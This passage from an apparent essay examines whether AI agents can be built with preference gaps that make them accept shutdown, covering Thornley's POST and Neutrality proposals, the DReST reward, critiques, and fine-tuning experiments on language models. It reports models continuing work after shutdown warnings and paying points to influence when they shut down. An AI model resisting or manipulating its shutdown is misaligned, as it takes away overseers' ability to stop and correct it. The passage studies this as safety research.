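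Training may also favour complete preferences for a reason unrelated to exploitation. Developers often show people two answers from a language model, ask which is better, and use the replies to train the model. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) object in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that this forces people to choose even when they find the answers incomparable. Such people may choose differently when they see the same pair again, and Benavoli and colleagues prove that they will then look irrational to a system that assumes human preferences are complete.

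This matters in their model because a robot must decide whether to act, do nothing or defer to a human whose preferences it is learning. The robot always remains under her supervision if she is rational, but if she makes mistakes, it does so only when it explicitly represents its uncertainty about her utility function. A robot that mistakes gaps in her preferences for errors may therefore be less willing to defer to her.

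Benavoli and colleagues show why a system should be able to represent gaps in a human's preferences, not that its own preferences will be incomplete. But training on forced choices gives a system little opportunity to learn to leave options unranked. If language models turn out to have few gaps in their own preferences, the format of their training data may partly explain why.

### Agents with no preference about when they shut down

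Elliott Thornley wants developers to deliberately create gaps in agents' preferences. He proved that, under certain assumptions, an agent that can influence whether someone presses its shutdown button will try to prevent the press if it prefers what would happen with the button unpressed, and will try to cause the press if it has the opposite preference. In *The Shutdown Problem*, he proposes training agents to have no preference between trajectories of different lengths, meaning courses of events in which the agent runs for different amounts of time before shutdown.

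Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, calls this condition Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. An agent that wants paperclips can prefer making five before an early shutdown to making four before a shutdown at the same time. But it has no preference between either of these and any trajectory with a later shutdown.

If an agent were indifferent between making five paperclips before an early shutdown and five before a late one, adding a sixth paperclip to the late case would give it a reason to delay shutdown. If it instead had a preferential gap between the two outcomes, meaning that it found them incomparable, it could still lack a preference after the sixth paperclip was added.

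Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers one option to another if it reliably chooses it, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. This raises the worry that the agent would resist shutdown at random. Thornley replies that a competent agent gives every trajectory length some probability. If it ruled a length out, no later evidence could change its mind, and it would bet everything it had against that length. Resisting and allowing shutdown are therefore lotteries over the same possible lengths, with different probabilities, and POST doesn't imply that the agent lacks a preference between such lotteries.

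His argument that the agent will allow shutdown has four steps.

1. POST and three further conditions imply that the agent has preferences only between lotteries that give some probability to exactly the same lengths.
2. If an agent has no preference between several outcomes, it prefers not to pay to make some of them more likely. Thornley calls this If Lack of Preference, Against Costly Shifts, or ILPACS.
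3. Together these imply Neutrality. If one lottery is at least as good as another given each possible length, and better given at least one, the agent chooses it, whatever the probabilities of the lengths.
4. Suppose that for every way of resisting shutdown, there is a way of allowing it that is at least as good given each length and better given at least one. Then a neutral agent that never chooses an option it disprefers to another available one will never resist.

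Thornley illustrates Neutrality with an agent that can give up a paperclip to make a late shutdown more likely.

| Choice | Early shutdown | Late shutdown | Average paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 90% chance, 1 paperclip | 10% chance, 3 paperclips | 1.2 |
| Resist | 10% chance, 0 paperclips | 90% chance, 2 paperclips | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises the average number of paperclips resists shutdown. A neutral agent allows it, because not resisting gets the agent one more paperclip whether shutdown comes early or late. If resisting did not reduce the number of paperclips, Neutrality would not determine whether the agent resists.

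The second step is the most doubtful. Thornley compares it to a customer who likes all the ice-cream flavours on a wheel equally well, or can't rank them, and so won't pay a dollar to bias the spin. This is convincing for ties, but an agent with gaps can reasonably disagree. The two-ends agent can't rank A against B. Suppose it must choose between a lottery with a 90% chance of A and a 10% chance of B, and one with a 10% chance of A− and a 90% chance of B−. At w = 0.4 the first is worth 4.2 and the second 5.22, while at w = 0.6 they are worth 5.8 and 3.78. Because the order reverses, the agent has a gap between the lotteries, so it may give up a point to make its second end more likely to benefit, which ILPACS forbids.

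Thornley also expects training to teach ILPACS. If a coffee-fetching agent bribes a barista for a better chance of getting the right-hand one of two identical cups, it wastes its user's money, so training will discourage the bribe. But users often care how long an agent keeps working, so training on their behalf might reward the agent for paying to continue.

### Would a complete counterpart do as well?

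An opponent can accept that agents with incomplete preferences are possible and still claim that each has a simpler, equally capable counterpart with complete preferences. This is plausible for the two-ends agent, because any single weight between 0.4 and 0.6 gives a counterpart that avoids dominated results and never has to remember what it turned down.

For a neutral agent, the counterpart can't be an ordinary expected utility maximiser. Suppose the agent prefers more paperclips to fewer, and a late shutdown leaves it with one, two, three or four. An early shutdown always leads to the same outcome, with utility *u*.

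Neutrality requires the agent to choose two paperclips over one in the late case, whatever this does to the chance of an early shutdown. If choosing two makes an early shutdown almost certain and choosing one makes it almost impossible, a maximiser will comply only if *u*, the utility it assigns to an early shutdown, is at least the utility of one paperclip. If the probabilities are reversed, it will comply only if *u* is at most the utility of two. The same reasoning applied to three and four paperclips requires *u* to be at least the utility of three. Since *u* cannot be both at most the utility of two and at least the utility of three, every maximiser with these preferences will sometimes accept fewer paperclips in the late case to influence when it shuts down.

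But a neutral agent's choices need not reveal that its preferences are incomplete. Thornley proves that POST and some further conditions imply a stronger property, Neutrality+, under which the agent maximises expected utility while ignoring the probabilities of different trajectory lengths. If it only ever chooses between lotteries over the same lengths, such an agent can rank every pair of options it meets. Its preference gaps still matter because they explain why it ignores those probabilities, even if an observer never sees it fail to rank two options. The prediction that capable agents will appear to have complete preferences could therefore be true of the agents Thornley wants to build.

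Benavoli and colleagues suggest another way to make a system accept shutdown. They would give the instruction to shut down absolute priority over every other task, so no gain on those tasks could outweigh it. This requires giving up continuity, the axiom for which Bales found no exploitability argument, but the system's preferences can still be complete. They acknowledge that such a priority is hard to learn from preference data.

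Even if a complete counterpart exists, whether training would produce it depends on what developers reward. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) uses a reward function called DReST, which gives an agent less reward for repeatedly choosing trajectories of the same length. Under DReST, an agent that always chooses the longest trajectory gets less reward than an equally skilled agent that varies its choice, even if the first agent's preferences are simpler. If developers instead reward only the total amount of work done, the agent that always keeps running does better.

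Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that neutral agents give up too much performance. In his example, an agent moves around a grid collecting coins, and a run lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three. An ordinary agent presses the button to collect more coins, but a neutral one randomises between the short and long runs, however many coins the long run offers. Thorstad compares the neutral agent to someone who reasons that they will be better off not having paid their taxes whether or not they go to jail, ignoring that not paying makes jail more likely.

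Thornley anticipates this kind of comparison with the example of someone who refuses to pay a criminal to protect their car, although paying makes a smashed windscreen less likely. Refusing is a mistake because the person prefers paying and having an intact windscreen to not paying and having a smashed one. The neutral agent has no corresponding preference for a longer trajectory, so it loses nothing by its own standards. That is a good defence of the agent's rationality, but it doesn't help a user who wanted more coins, and competition between developers depends on what users want.

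Thorstad also doubts that developers need to accept this drawback. In an experiment he discusses, the three most capable models tested kept working after a shutdown warning between 88% and 95% of the time. But when other researchers told three leading models how to comply with strengthened shutdown instructions, the resistance disappeared.

### Looking for gaps in language models

*Utility Engineering* (2025) tests whether a language model's stated preferences across many scenarios fit a single utility function, and reports that they become increasingly coherent as models become more capable. This is evidence against the view that models answer such questions haphazardly. It is weaker evidence that their preferences are complete, because a model forced to choose between two options has to answer even if it finds them incomparable. Its answers would then look like a preference if they were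 consistent, and like a tie or noise if they varied.

A better test would make one option slightly worse and ask again. The prompts in *Beyond Mimicry* (2025) come close to this. A model chooses 1, 2 or 3 and receives that many points, but choosing 3 also brings a period of shutdown, rated from 0 to 10 for length. In another version, the penalty is human oversight. Varying the penalty could show where a model stops choosing 3. If its answers varied at some penalty, one could add a point to option 3 and ask again. Answers that still varied would suggest a gap in its preferences. However, the prompt also gives the model the goal of maximising points, so a model that always chooses 3 may only be following instructions.

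Thornley and several collaborators have since tried to train language models to have preference gaps. They fine-tuned four models with DReST and compared them with versions fine-tuned to maximise an ordinary task score. Most of the 2,048 training prompts offered four options, each pairing a better or worse piece of work with an earlier or later shutdown. The team used 500 new prompts to measure how randomly each model chose between shutdown times, on a scale from 0 (always the same time) to 1 (an even split).

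In another 500 prompts, a model could give up points to make a later shutdown more likely. In one prompt, it had a 65% chance of an early shutdown with a score of 3 and a 35% chance of a late shutdown with a score of 9. Giving up two points in either case would raise the chance of a late shutdown to 75%. This would increase the model's average score from 5.1 to 5.5, but it would violate Neutrality.

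| Model | Randomness, ordinary training | Randomness, DReST | Paid to influence shutdown, ordinary training | Paid to influence shutdown, DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.03 | 0.80 | 87.0% | 67.7% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.02 | 0.76 | 98.4% | 93.4% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 0.06 | 0.65 | 86.1% | 66.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.04 | 0.88 | 94.4% | 75.4% |

General noise doesn't explain these results well. The DReST models still almost always chose the better work over the worse for a given shutdown time. They also influenced shutdown in at least 95% of answers when doing so improved the score for at least one of the two shutdown times and lowered it for neither. The order of the options had partly driven the team's earlier results, so the team randomised it in these tests. Nearly all the randomness in the models' choices remained when the team compared answers given in the same order.

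Indifference is harder to rule out, because DReST rewards the model for its score relative to the best available for the shutdown time it chose. A model that learned to value this relative score would be indifferent between the best early and best late options in every prompt, so it would also choose at random. A model that values absolute scores, by contrast, can't be indifferent between an early shutdown with a score of 5 and each of two late shutdowns with scores of 6 and 9. A test could separate the two explanations by describing all four pieces of work but offering only the better early one and the worse late one. A model with the intended preferential gap would still sometimes choose each option, while one that valued relative scores would choose the early one.

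The DReST models' behavior is a problem for the theory. According to Thornley's argument, an agent that lacks preferences between lengths and meets the other conditions should never accept a lower score for every length in order to influence shutdown. The DReST models did so in about two thirds of answers or more, although Qwen3-14B's rate fell to 44.6% in a separate test where doing so raised the average score only slightly. Either their random choice between guaranteed outcomes didn't carry over fully to lotteries, or they don't satisfy ILPACS. Larger models might behave differently, but the two-ends agent could also choose at random between A and B and still accept a loss to make one of them more likely.
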